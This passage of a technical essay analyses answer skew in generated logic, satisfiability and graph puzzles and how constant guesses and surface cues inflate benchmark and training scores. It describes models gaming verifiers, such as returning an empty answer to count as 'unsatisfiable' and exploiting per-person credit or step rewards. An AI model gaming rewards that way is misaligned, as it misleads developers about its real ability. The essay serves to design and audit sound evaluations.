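With more people the full enumeration gets out of hand, but the chance that a given assignment fits a random puzzle, before the filter, is easy to estimate. Fix who is a knight and who is a knave, and suppose a plain claim is equally likely to be true or false. "Not" keeps the chance at one half. An "and" of two plain claims is true a quarter of the time, an "or" three quarters, an "if … then" also three quarters (it is false only if the first half is true and the second false), and an "if and only if" half the time. If the plain claim and the five compounds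 are equally likely, a random sentence is true with probability

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac12+\frac12+\frac14+\frac34+\frac34+\frac12\right)=\frac{13}{24}\approx 54\%$$

"And" and "or" cancel out, so the whole tilt comes from "if … then", which has no opposite number in the grammar. Knights need true sentences and knaves need false ones, so an assignment with $k$ knights fits with probability

$$\left(\frac{13}{24}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{11}{24}\right)^{N-k}$$

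For eight people, all-knights fits 0.74% of random puzzles and all-knaves fits 0.19%. An even spread would give each of them 0.39%.

These figures assume six equally likely statement types, but the appendix leaves the number unclear. It lists "lying" and "telling the truth" under the single heading of leaf statements, yet each also has its own label in the code, so the program might treat them as separate types. With seven types, a random sentence would be true with probability 15/28, and all-knights would fit 0.68% of the time. The public data suggest six. In 100 five-person puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the first speaker makes a plain claim 18 times, while six equally likely types would give about 17 and seven about 29. (The other counts are 14 for "not", 24 for "and", 18 for "or", 12 for "if … then" and 14 for "if and only if".) These puzzles have all been through the filter, which may favour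 some types over others, so the counts are only a rough check on what the program draws.

Redrawing banned sentences also affects the odds. Banning "I am lying" makes a random sentence more likely to fit either kind of speaker, because that claim is false when a knight says it and true when a knave does. Banning compounds with identical halves slightly shifts the odds for compounds. With both rules in place, all-knights fits 0.77% of random eight-person puzzles and all-knaves fits 0.27%, so the tilt is a little milder than the simple calculation suggests. With two people, the rules happen to cancel the tilt completely, and each of the four answers fits equally often before the filter is applied.

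We still don't know what the filter does to larger puzzles. As the toy generator shows, an assignment can fit as often as any other and still never be the only one that fits, so we need to count knights in generated puzzles. In 13 ten-person puzzles from a public dataset, 70 of the 130 people are knights. This 54% matches the simple calculation's prediction, but the standard error is more than 4 percentage points, so the sample would look much the same without any tilt. Separating 54% from 50% by two standard errors would take around 600 people, or 60 such puzzles, assuming the roles within a puzzle are independent. Someone with the generator can make that many in moments.

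The skew barely helps a guesser who has to name everyone's role, because doubling a 0.4% chance still leaves it below 1%. It matters more if the verifier gives credit for each correct role.

### Credit for the whole answer or for each person

Xie and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it gets every person right. Under this rule a coin flipper scores $1/2^N$. A developer might prefer to pay for each correct role, because a weak model will hardly ever get all of eight people right and would then have nothing to learn from. But a coin flipper then earns half the credit on average, as in the earlier example with three people, and adding more people doesn't lower that:

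| People | Possible answers | Coin flipper, all or nothing | Coin flipper, credit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.4% | 50% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, larger puzzles are harder to guess as well as to solve. Giving credit for each person correctly identified removes that protection against guessing. On an eight-person puzzle, flipping a coin for each person earns at least three quarters of the credit 14% of the time. A model could also exploit the skew towards knights. Always answering that everyone is a knight would earn 54% of the credit on average if knights are as common as the simple calculation suggests.

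In the toy two-person generator, "both are knights" is never correct. If each person is scored separately, it still earns exactly half a point on every puzzle, because exactly one of the two is always a knight. A developer watching only the average reward couldn't tell a model that always gives this answer from one that guesses by coin flip, or from one that gets half the puzzles entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

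The choice of scoring rule also changes how steeply performance seems to fall as puzzles grow. Of the 17 models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, none except OpenAI's o1 scored above 70% on puzzles with two people or 11% on puzzles with eight. Corrected for uniform guessing, these scores are 0.60 and 0.11. If we assume, only for comparison, that a model gets each person right independently, 70% with two people means it gets about 84% of people right, and 11% with eight means about 76%. Corrected for a baseline of one half, these per-person scores fall from 0.67 to 0.52, which looks like a far smaller loss of ability.

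Real errors are correlated, though, because solvers often start by assuming that one person is a knight and follow the consequences, so a single mistake can reverse several people's roles. The answer to one puzzle in *training knight knave 7*, a companion set with seven people, is three heroes followed by four villains. Reversing all seven roles still satisfies four of the seven sentences. A model that gave the reversed answer would score zero out of seven despite a good deal of consistent reasoning, while random guessing would average three and a half.

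The question and the stored answer look the same under both rules, so the dataset alone doesn't show which baseline applies. Anyone taking over an existing generator has to read its scoring function and run the constant guesses through it.

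## Satisfiability: when the clause count gives away the verdict

In a satisfiability puzzle, the solver must decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. The answer is either yes or no, and if the generator draws the conditions at random, the number of conditions largely determines which one is correct.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, present such puzzles as a group of people choosing from a menu. One of them, Jay, likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. Jay is satisfied if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille or leaves out the pie:

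$$(\text{nachos} \lor \text{ratatouille} \lor \lnot\text{pie})$$

Each dish is a variable that is true if the dish is ordered and false if it isn't. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In 3-SAT, the best-known version of the problem, every clause has three literals. A random generator fixes the number of variables $n$ and draws $m$ clauses, each with three random variables, and negates each variable with probability 1/2.

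### Clause density

Each extra clause rules out some assignments, so a formula with more clauses per variable is less likely to be satisfiable. This ratio, $\alpha = m/n$, is called the clause density. Large random 3-SAT formulas are almost always satisfiable below a density of about 4.26 and almost always unsatisfiable above it. As *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random $k$-SAT Solutions* (2026) explains, Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the change is sharp, but not at what density it happens.

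A short calculation shows how strong the skew becomes. Take any fixed assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all three literals come out false, which happens one time in eight. The assignment therefore satisfies all $m$ clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$, and since there are $2^n$ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

The probability that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions. These are the expected numbers for 75 variables:

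| Clause density | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | about 23 million |
| 4.0 | about 151,000 |
| 4.5 | about 1,000 |
| 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 5.5 | 0.045 |

At a density of 5.5, at most about 4.5% of formulas are satisfiable, so always answering "unsatisfiable" scores at least about 95.5%. The calculation gives no useful limit at 4.5 or 5.0, although both are past the threshold, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average number of solutions even though most formulas have none.

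The threshold describes large formulas, but puzzles for language models are often small. With 10 variables and a density of 5.5, the expected number of solutions is 0.66, so by the same argument up to two thirds of formulas could be satisfiable. Anyone generating small puzzles should run a solver and count the verdicts at each setting.

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the menu study, used a pool of 60,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and densities up to 11. Of these, 39,909 were satisfiable, so always guessing "satisfiable" scores 67%. A guesser who also uses the density can do better, because no unsatisfiable formula in the pool had a density below 2.6. Many generators set difficulty by the number of clauses, but adding clauses without adding variables also changes which verdict is the better guess.

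### Models that answer "satisfiable" at every density

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested how language models respond to this skew. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities: 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. A standard solver, MiniSat, supplied the correct verdicts. They asked the models for a verdict, a satisfying assignment if there was one, and the number of decisions and dead ends in the search.

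Most of the models answered "satisfiable" whatever the density, so their accuracy followed the share of satisfiable formulas, falling from nearly 100% at a density of 3.5 towards 0 at 5.0 and above. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o1, did much better than the rest at high densities. GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" verdicts fell steadily as the density rose, though later and more gradually than the true share. A solver makes the most decisions near the threshold, but the decision counts that the models reported for their own searches did not peak there.

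Other standard measures fared no better than accuracy. Precision is the share of a model's "satisfiable" verdicts that are right, recall is the share of satisfiable formulas it identifies, and F1 combines the two. At a density of 3.5, where every formula in the sample was satisfiable, a constant answer of "satisfiable" gets a perfect 1 on all three. In a group with no satisfiable formulas, recall is zero divided by zero. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which many researchers prefer for unbalanced data, has a similar problem:

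$$\frac{s\,u - s'\,u'}{\sqrt{S \, U \, V_S \, V_U}}$$

Here $s$ and $u$ count the correct verdicts of "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", and $s'$ and $u'$ count the incorrect ones. $S$ and $U$ are the numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and $V_S$ and $V_U$ are how often the model gives each verdict. The coefficient is undefined if a group contains no satisfiable formulas ($S = 0$) or if the model never answers "unsatisfiable" ($V_U = 0$).

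This doesn't seem to be a fault in the measures, because no measure based on verdicts can distinguish a solver from a constant guess when every formula in a group has the same verdict. Pooling the five densities would make all the measures defined, but it would also reward a guesser who answers "satisfiable" at the two lowest densities and "unsatisfiable" at the other three.

GPT-5's results are open to the same doubt. Its verdicts may have followed the density because it searched for solutions, or because it treated long formulas as unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues suggest that some models associate long inputs with unsatisfiability. In one example from their study, the prompt told the model to return an empty dictionary if no solution existed. Faced with a long formula, the model wrote that solving it by hand was unfeasible and returned an empty dictionary, which a verifier would count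 as "unsatisfiable". That answer is usually correct at high densities, so a model can earn credit by giving up. A generator's author can avoid this by giving the model a separate way to answer that it doesn't know.

Zhang and colleagues then tested models on formulas whose answers go against the skew. They generated formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, 70 at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. Accuracy dropped sharply once formulas had 25 or more variables. Models trained for long reasoning did better than general-purpose ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed almost completely on larger formulas. But since every correct verdict is "unsatisfiable", a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. o1 had tended to answer "unsatisfiable" in the experiment with five densities, which could partly explain its good results here.

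### Matched pairs and the Accurate Differentiation Rate

To get around both constant answers, Zhang and colleagues gave each unsatisfiable formula a nearly identical satisfiable partner. Their program tries three edits in order and stops as soon as MiniSat finds the result satisfiable:

1. It flips one literal in a randomly chosen clause, changing $x$ to $\lnot x$ or the reverse.
2. It replaces one literal with another variable.
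3. It deletes one clause.

The model sees each formula separately. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which it gets both verdicts right:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\text{both verdicts in pair } i \text{ are correct}\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs. A constant answer always gets exactly one member right and scores 0. A coin flipper scores 0.25, and no guesser that treats the two members alike can do better on average. If it answers "satisfiable" with probability $p$ to either one, it gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

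GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50, but the second figure comes from an extra run in which only about 20% of attempts finished before timing out. The 0.35 must exclude the unfinished attempts, because otherwise it couldn't exceed 0.20. If this run used 70 pairs, like the others, GPT-5 finished both formulas in at most about 14 of them. The standard error would then be roughly 13 percentage points, which puts GPT-5's score within one standard error of a coin flipper's. The formulas it finished were probably also easier than the rest.

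Most other models were around 50% accurate on problems with 25 or more variables, and their ADR was often below 0.2. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in the study, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than language models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on 2-SAT, an easier problem where every clause has two literals and fast algorithms exist. GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond 10. This is some evidence that the measure responds to problem difficulty. They also translated the 3-SAT formulas into problems about packing objects, and the models gave the same verdict on both versions 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of consistent reasoning than it seems, because a model that always answers "satisfiable" would give matching verdicts every time.

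### What the pair score adds to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues present ADR as stricter than accuracy, and it is never higher. The comparison changes once accuracy is corrected for chance. Half of the formulas in a set of pairs are satisfiable, so the constant guess scores 50% and the chance-corrected score is $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. The bounds in their paper imply that

$$2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 \;\le\; \text{ADR} \;\le\; \text{accuracy}$$

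so ADR is never lower than the corrected score. On a set of graph-colouring formulas, for example, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning, but correcting the accuracy for chance gives 0.54, which is lower still.

ADR also mixes a model's ability with its bias toward one answer. A model that solves nothing and randomly answers "satisfiable" 90% of the time has an expected ADR of 0.09, while one that answers by coin flip has an expected ADR of 0.25. Both have a corrected accuracy of 0. An ADR below 0.25 therefore shows only that a model tends to give both members of a pair the same answer, not that it is worse at logic than a coin flip.

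The pairs are the more valuable part of the method. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same length, density and vocabulary, so a guesser relying on those features will usually give both the same verdict and get one wrong. This keeps such guessing from inflating ordinary accuracy as well as ADR. It also makes the pairs useful in training, where a developer could give a reward only when both verdicts are right.

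### Cues left by the editing

Deleting a clause makes the satisfiable formula one clause shorter than its partner. A policy trained on thousands of pairs might learn to use this difference, though a model new to the generator can't do much with it because it sees one formula at a time. With 50 variables, densities from 3.5 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 give original formulas of 175, 180, 185, 190, 195 or 200 clauses, so a formula with 184 clauses must have had one deleted and is satisfiable. With 10 variables, the original formulas have 35 to 40 clauses, and only a count of 34 shows that a formula is satisfiable.

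How much this matters depends on how many pairs needed a deletion, but a generator can always avoid deleting a clause. Suppose that deleting a certain clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Any solution to the shortened formula must make all three literals in the deleted clause false, or it would have solved the original too. Negating any one of those literals makes the clause true under that solution. The program can therefore put the clause back with one literal negated, which gives a satisfiable formula of the same length as the original.

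The choice of formulas is harder to fix. At a density of 3.5 nearly all large random formulas are satisfiable, and Zhang and colleagues built their pairs from the exceptions. These may be unsatisfiable because a few clauses contradict each other, rather than because hundreds of clauses together rule out every assignment. If so, a model only has to spot those few clauses. An auditor can check by using a solver to find an unsatisfiable core, a subset of clauses that can't all be true together, in each formula and comparing the core sizes with those of formulas near the threshold.

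### How NeuroSAT's pairs were built

An older construction avoids both problems. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, needed training data for NeuroSAT, a small neural network that reads a formula as a graph. They warned that it is easy to create satisfiability problems that a network can classify perfectly from "crude statistics". Their program works like this:

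1. It adds random clauses one at a time and runs a solver after each.
2. It stops at the first clause that makes the formula unsatisfiable.
3. It flips one literal in that last clause to get the satisfiable partner.

The flip always works, for the same reason that it can replace a deletion. Both formulas have the same number of clauses, so exactly half of the formulas of any given length are satisfiable. The program also has no need to search for rare formulas at low density. It keeps every formula it starts, and each ends up just past the point where it stopped being satisfiable. With 40 variables this takes almost 200 clauses on average. (The clauses vary in length and have a little over four literals on average, so the 3-SAT threshold doesn't apply.)

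To check for easy cues, Selsam and colleagues tried to train a more conventional network, an LSTM, on the same problems. It couldn't get above 50% accuracy even on its training set. This is some evidence that the problems lack easy cues, though a different network might find one that the LSTM missed.

NeuroSAT reached 85% accuracy, with 96% on unsatisfiable problems and 73% on satisfiable ones. It seems to search for a solution and answer "unsatisfiable" until it finds one. The researchers could read a correct assignment out of its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable problems. It never answered "unsatisfiable" with high confidence, so most of its correct answers on unsatisfiable problems were defaults. Matched pairs forced the network to learn how to find solutions, but not how to prove that none exists.

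Anyone who uses this construction for a language model should shuffle the clauses to hide which one was added last. A language model reads the clauses in order, unlike NeuroSAT, which ignores their order by design. In the unsatisfiable formula, every literal of the last clause is false in every solution to the earlier clauses. A variable that the earlier clauses force to be true probably appears in them more often without a negation than with one. A model could therefore guess "unsatisfiable" whenever each literal in the last clause has the opposite sign from most earlier appearances of its variable.

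Selsam and colleagues also trained the same network on pairs in which each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three known contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. The satisfiable partner contained the same clauses with one literal flipped. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test problem correctly, but it appears to have memorised the three contradictions, and Selsam and colleagues didn't expect it to recognise any others. It would still have a perfect ADR on these pairs, so classifying both members of a pair correctly is strong evidence of reasoning only if the contradictions vary.

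### SATBench: balanced verdicts and unbalanced models

Satisfiability puzzles for language models usually come as stories. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated 2,100 of them for *SATBench* by having GPT-4o turn formulas into scenarios, such as musicians deciding which genres to perform. At each of three difficulty levels, each model's published overall accuracy is the unweighted average of its accuracies on satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles. This implies that the two verdicts are equally common at every level, so always giving the same verdict scores 50%.

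SATBench's balance of satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles can't have come from plain random 3-SAT. Its formulas average 36 variables and 21 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable, and random three-literal formulas at that density are nearly always satisfiable. But SATBench also allows clauses with a single literal, such as "Alice does not perform in jazz", and a few of these can lead to a contradiction. If unsatisfiable puzzles contain more of them, a model could use their number to guess the answer. A small classifier trained on counts of these short clauses could test this.

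The benchmark's main value here is that it reports results for each verdict separately. These are the scores of four models on the hard puzzles, which have 31 to 50 clauses, along with the chance-corrected score that follows from them:

| Model | Satisfiable puzzles | Unsatisfiable puzzles | Overall | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 62.3% | 0.25 |
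| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o got 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles right and 81.1% of the unsatisfiable ones wrong. If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, it said "satisfiable" equally often in both cases, so its verdict carried no information. A habit of answering "satisfiable" is enough to explain these results, though unsatisfiable puzzles may also be harder because, as Wei and colleagues suggest, they can require a search through every assignment. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the unsatisfiable puzzles.

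A random baseline of 50% means little for puzzles that all have the same correct answer, because a constant guess scores either 0 or 100%. Wei and colleagues also use that baseline when they describe o4-mini's 65.0% on hard unsatisfiable puzzles as close to random. Its results on both kinds of puzzle are more informative. It got 91% of the satisfiable puzzles right and only 35% of the unsatisfiable ones wrong, so its verdicts clearly depended on the puzzle.

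Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the models' explanations supported their correct verdicts. Across all difficulty levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles satisfiable but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. On unsatisfiable puzzles the drop was much smaller, from 66.4% to 61.1%. The judge agreed with human checkers 93% of the time, so its mistakes were far too few to explain the difference. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found the same tendency with a different generator, where Llama 3.3 70B answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas. That study therefore also required a satisfying assignment that a program could check.

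Newer models do much better on SATBench. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested several on 525 SATBench puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93%, well above what any guess based on the overall balance could achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. The paper reports only one accuracy for each model, so we can't tell whether Haiku nearly always answered "satisfiable", guessed evenly, or solved some puzzles and failed to answer others. Sun and Meel used the remaining 1,575 puzzles for reinforcement learning and penalized wrong verdicts to discourage guessing.

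## Yes/no questions about random graphs

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Generators usually make one at random by fixing the number of nodes, $n$, and adding an edge between each pair with probability $p$. The puzzle lists the edges and asks a yes/no question, such as whether the graph contains a cycle (a route that returns to its starting node without repeating an edge), whether a path connects two particular nodes, or whether a particular edge is present. The density $p$ largely determines which answer is more common, much as clause density does for satisfiability.

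### How the answers shift with density

A graph with $n$ nodes and at least $n$ edges must contain a cycle. Suppose we start with only the nodes and add the edges one at a time. An edge between two separate pieces merges them, which can happen at most $n-1$ times. Any other edge joins two nodes that already have a path between them, so it closes a cycle.

Ten nodes have 45 possible edges, so $p = 0.5$ gives 22.5 edges on average, and only about one graph in 30,000 has fewer than ten. The answer to the cycle question is therefore yes more than 99.99% of the time. These are the shares of ten-node graphs with the answer yes at several densities:

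| $p$ | Average number of edges | Is there a cycle? | Is there a path between two given nodes? | Is a given edge present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 15% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 72% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 13.5 | 97% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | above 99.99% | 99.6% | 50% |

The most common answer to the path question changes from no to yes between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$. Where it changes depends on the size of the graph, because the chance of a path depends on the average number of neighbours per node. In large graphs, most pairs of nodes have a path between them once that average passes about 1.7. If an author doubles the nodes from ten to twenty to make the puzzle harder but keeps $p$ at 0.1, the share of yes answers rises from 23% to more than half.

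Drawing a new $p$ for every graph, evenly between 0 and 1, looks like a fair way out. For the edge question it does balance the answers, so the constant guess scores 1/2. But a guesser who can tell whether the graph is dense or sparse answers yes when $p$ is above 1/2 and no otherwise, and scores

$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\,1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The guesser can count the listed edges instead of knowing $p$, and this works just as well. This matters less than it might seem, because a solver only has to look for the edge in the list.

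The cycle question is easier to guess. With ten nodes and $p$ drawn uniformly, 83% of graphs have a cycle. Answering yes when a graph has eight or more edges, and no otherwise, scores 97% without looking for a cycle.

A solver can often guess the answer to the path question by checking whether both nodes appear in the edge list, because a node with no edges can't have a path to any other node. At $p = 0.2$, answering yes whenever both nodes appear scores 89%, compared with 64% for the constant guess. If the author discards surplus yes questions until the two answers are equally common, the constant guess falls to 50%, but checking for both nodes still scores 84%.

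### The baselines of NLGraph and GraphQA

In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) balanced their path questions in exactly this way. Their benchmark, NLGraph, uses a random baseline of 50% for its true/false tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 84% without worked examples on the easy path questions, whose graphs have five to ten nodes. The guesser above would score about the same, but NLGraph's settings are different, so the match may be a coincidence.

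Better evidence that the models used such a cue comes from two special kinds of graph, chains and cliques, on which accuracy fell by more than 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging by how often the list mentions a node. In a chain, the list mentions each node at most twice, even though a path links them all. In a clique, where every node is joined to every other, each node appears many times, whether or not the other node in the question belongs to the same clique.

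For the cycle question, NLGraph starts with graphs that have no cycles, keeps some unchanged, and adds edges to the rest to create cycles. The answers are balanced, but the graphs with cycles tend to have more edges. If the starting graphs are connected, those left unchanged have $n-1$ edges, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and those with added edges have at least $n$, so counting edges always gives the answer. If the starting graphs are disconnected, the edge counts can overlap, which makes them a weaker cue.

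Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50% on the cycle questions at all three difficulty levels. Random guessing would produce that result about once in 12,000 attempts, so the model almost certainly gave the same answer every time.

*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) introduced GraphQA, which leaves the skew in and reports it. Its random graphs have 5 to 20 nodes and a uniformly drawn $p$. The edge is absent in 53.96% of the edge questions, and there is a cycle in 81.96% of the cycle questions, close to the 83% calculated above for ten nodes. Without examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 62B averaged 76.0% on cycles and 44.5% on edges. Its cycle score is lower than always answering yes would get, though it would suggest some ability to find cycles if the baseline were 50%.

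Beating the majority baseline isn't enough either. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports GraphQA results for GraphWiz, a model trained on graph problems. GraphWiz got 95.4% of the cycle questions right, but only 13.0% of the node-count questions and 2.8% of the shortest-path questions. If about 82% of the cycle answers were still yes, its cycle score is well above what it would get by always answering yes, and roughly what it would get by guessing from the number of edges. A model that miscounts nodes so often may not be counting edges exactly, but a rough estimate of the graph's density would usually be enough to guess correctly.

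### Newer training sets

Yes/no graph questions remain common in training data. *G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train models on Erdős, a collection of 100,000 questions covering 50 graph tasks. Several tasks have yes/no answers, including whether the graph has a cycle. The graphs are pieces of real networks rather than random graphs, so the table above doesn't apply to them, and finding the skew would require counting the answers.

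The paper contains a useful baseline, although Guo and colleagues included it for another purpose. They trained a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model on questions paired with answers, without any reasoning. This copy scored 98% on the cycle question, while the model they trained with reinforcement learning scored 89%. The copy may have learned to detect cycles internally, or it may have learned a cue. It gave the right number of edges for only 31% of graphs, but it could still have estimated the number roughly. Either way, it answered without written reasoning, so a score of 89% on this task is no evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to search for cycles in its written reasoning.

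A sample question from GraphPile, the training corpus in *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025), asks whether a graph with ten nodes and 13 edges contains a cycle. The worked solution traces one, but counting edges would have been enough, because an undirected graph with at least as many edges as nodes always contains a cycle. One sample can't show how common such questions are.

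Some developers reward correct reasoning steps as well as correct answers. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on path questions in which a correct answer earns 1, correct formatting 0.1 and each correct step 0.05, while a hallucination loses 2. A well-formatted lucky guess earns 1.1, as much as 22 correct steps. A response with no steps also leaves little room for hallucination, so guessing may be safer for a model that often misreads the graph.

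Other developers have moved away from yes/no questions. All nine tasks in the benchmark from *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) ask for a number or a node.

### The generator's skew and the model's leaning

PaLM's 76.0% is the product of two things: a generator that mostly makes graphs with cycles, and a model that mostly says there is one. Let $q$ be the share of questions with the answer yes, and let $A_{\text{yes}}$ and $A_{\text{no}}$ be the model's accuracy on each kind of question. Its overall accuracy is

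$$q A_{\text{yes}} + (1-q) A_{\text{no}} = \frac{A_{\text{yes}} + A_{\text{no}}}{2} + \left(q - \tfrac12\right)\left(A_{\text{yes}} - A_{\text{no}}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the accuracy the model would have on balanced questions. The second is positive when the generator and the model are skewed toward the same answer, so that measured accuracy overstates the model's ability. It is negative when they are skewed toward opposite answers, and measured accuracy then understates that ability.

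Fatemi and colleagues also tested PaLM 62B on complete graphs, where every possible edge is present and there is always a cycle, and on path graphs, which are single chains and never have one. It scored 91.7% on the complete graphs and 5.9% on the path graphs. If its wrong answers were all the opposite verdict, it said there was a cycle at least nine times out of ten on both kinds of graph. If it treated random graphs with cycles like the complete graphs and those without like the path graphs, it would score 76.2% on GraphQA's random graphs. It scored 76.3% on them in that experiment. The same behaviour would score 49% on balanced questions, and 21% on a generator that made cycles in only 18% of graphs.

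Results on only one kind of graph can also make a change in how often a model answers "yes" look like progress. When Fatemi and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, accuracy on path graphs rose from 5.9% to 19.7%, which they report as an improvement. But accuracy on complete graphs fell from 91.7% to 69.3%, so the average of the two fell.

An Eulerian path uses every edge exactly once, and a graph can have one only if at most two of its nodes have an odd number of edges. In ten-node graphs with $p = 0.5$, this happens 9% of the time. On these graphs, a model that always answers yes would score at most 9% when asked whether there is an Eulerian path and almost 100% when asked whether there is a cycle.

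Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024) balanced the yes and no answers to their Eulerian-path questions in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?* and found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did no better than chance. They read the responses and noticed a tendency to answer yes. Claude 2 and Llama 2 scored slightly above chance, but each setting had only ten questions, so a score from random guessing would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

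Agrawal and colleagues also gave the models grids of one-way connections in which no valid path existed. All five models consistently failed to recognise this, though GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed some ability to. The wording may partly explain the failures, since the basic prompt includes the question "What is the shortest path", which implies that there is one.

Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, found the same leaning with more questions. For each difficulty level, they used 250 pairs of nodes with a path between them and 250 without. On the hardest undirected graphs, with each node's neighbours listed, GPT-4 got about 99% of the connected pairs right. It also got every pair right when one node had no edges, which a reader can tell because that node is missing from the list. When both nodes had edges but lay in unconnected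 parts of the graph, its accuracy was 30%.

### Current models often answer no

Those models are all out of date, and the leaning has since reversed in at least one setting. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) asked eight newer models whether a chain of citations links two scientific papers, with the relevant references scattered through a prompt of up to 200,000 tokens. It assigned the answers in pairs, one yes and one no. Every graph has two separate parts that the program builds in the same way, and only the location of the target paper differs between a yes and a no, so neither density nor the number of edges reveals the answer.

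When the path had only four papers, every model tested scored at least 88%. The table shows the results for paths with 32 papers. The corrected score is $A_{\text{yes}} + A_{\text{no}} - 1$.

| Model | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 19% | 95% | 0.15 |
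| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 36% | 0.36 |

There were only 21 yes questions and 22 no questions, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting, so small differences between the models mean little. But their leanings toward yes or no are too strong to be noise.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered 29 of the 43 questions correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured no and Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured yes. If a generator had made yes the correct answer to 80% of the questions, the same behaviour would have given Gemini 3.1 Pro 47% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87%. If no had been correct for 80%, the scores would have been 87% and 49%.

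The models that answered no seem to have stopped searching early. Tran and Saparov tested this with multiple-choice questions about which of four papers was reachable, adding a fifth option, "none of them", that was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the new option 85 times out of 100, so its accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote only about half as much as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

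## What reinforcement learning teaches when guesses are rewarded

If either yes or no is the more common answer in the generated puzzles, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give that answer, even when its answers don't depend on the puzzle. The size of this effect depends on how skewed the answers are, the training algorithm and how often the model already gives the common answer.

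### The pull towards the common answer

Suppose a policy answers yes with probability $q$ whatever the puzzle is, and a share $c$ of the correct answers is yes. Its average reward is $cq + (1-c)(1-q)$, which changes by $2c-1$ for each unit of $q$. Training adjusts $q$ only indirectly, through the model's parameters. The simplest version has a single parameter, the log-odds $\theta$ of answering yes, and $q$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $q(1-q)$. The plain policy gradient, which follows the slope of the average reward, therefore pushes $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

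$$(2c-1)\,q(1-q)$$

Training pushes the policy towards yes or no, whichever is the answer to more of the puzzles. The push weakens as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, because the policy then hardly ever samples the other answer.

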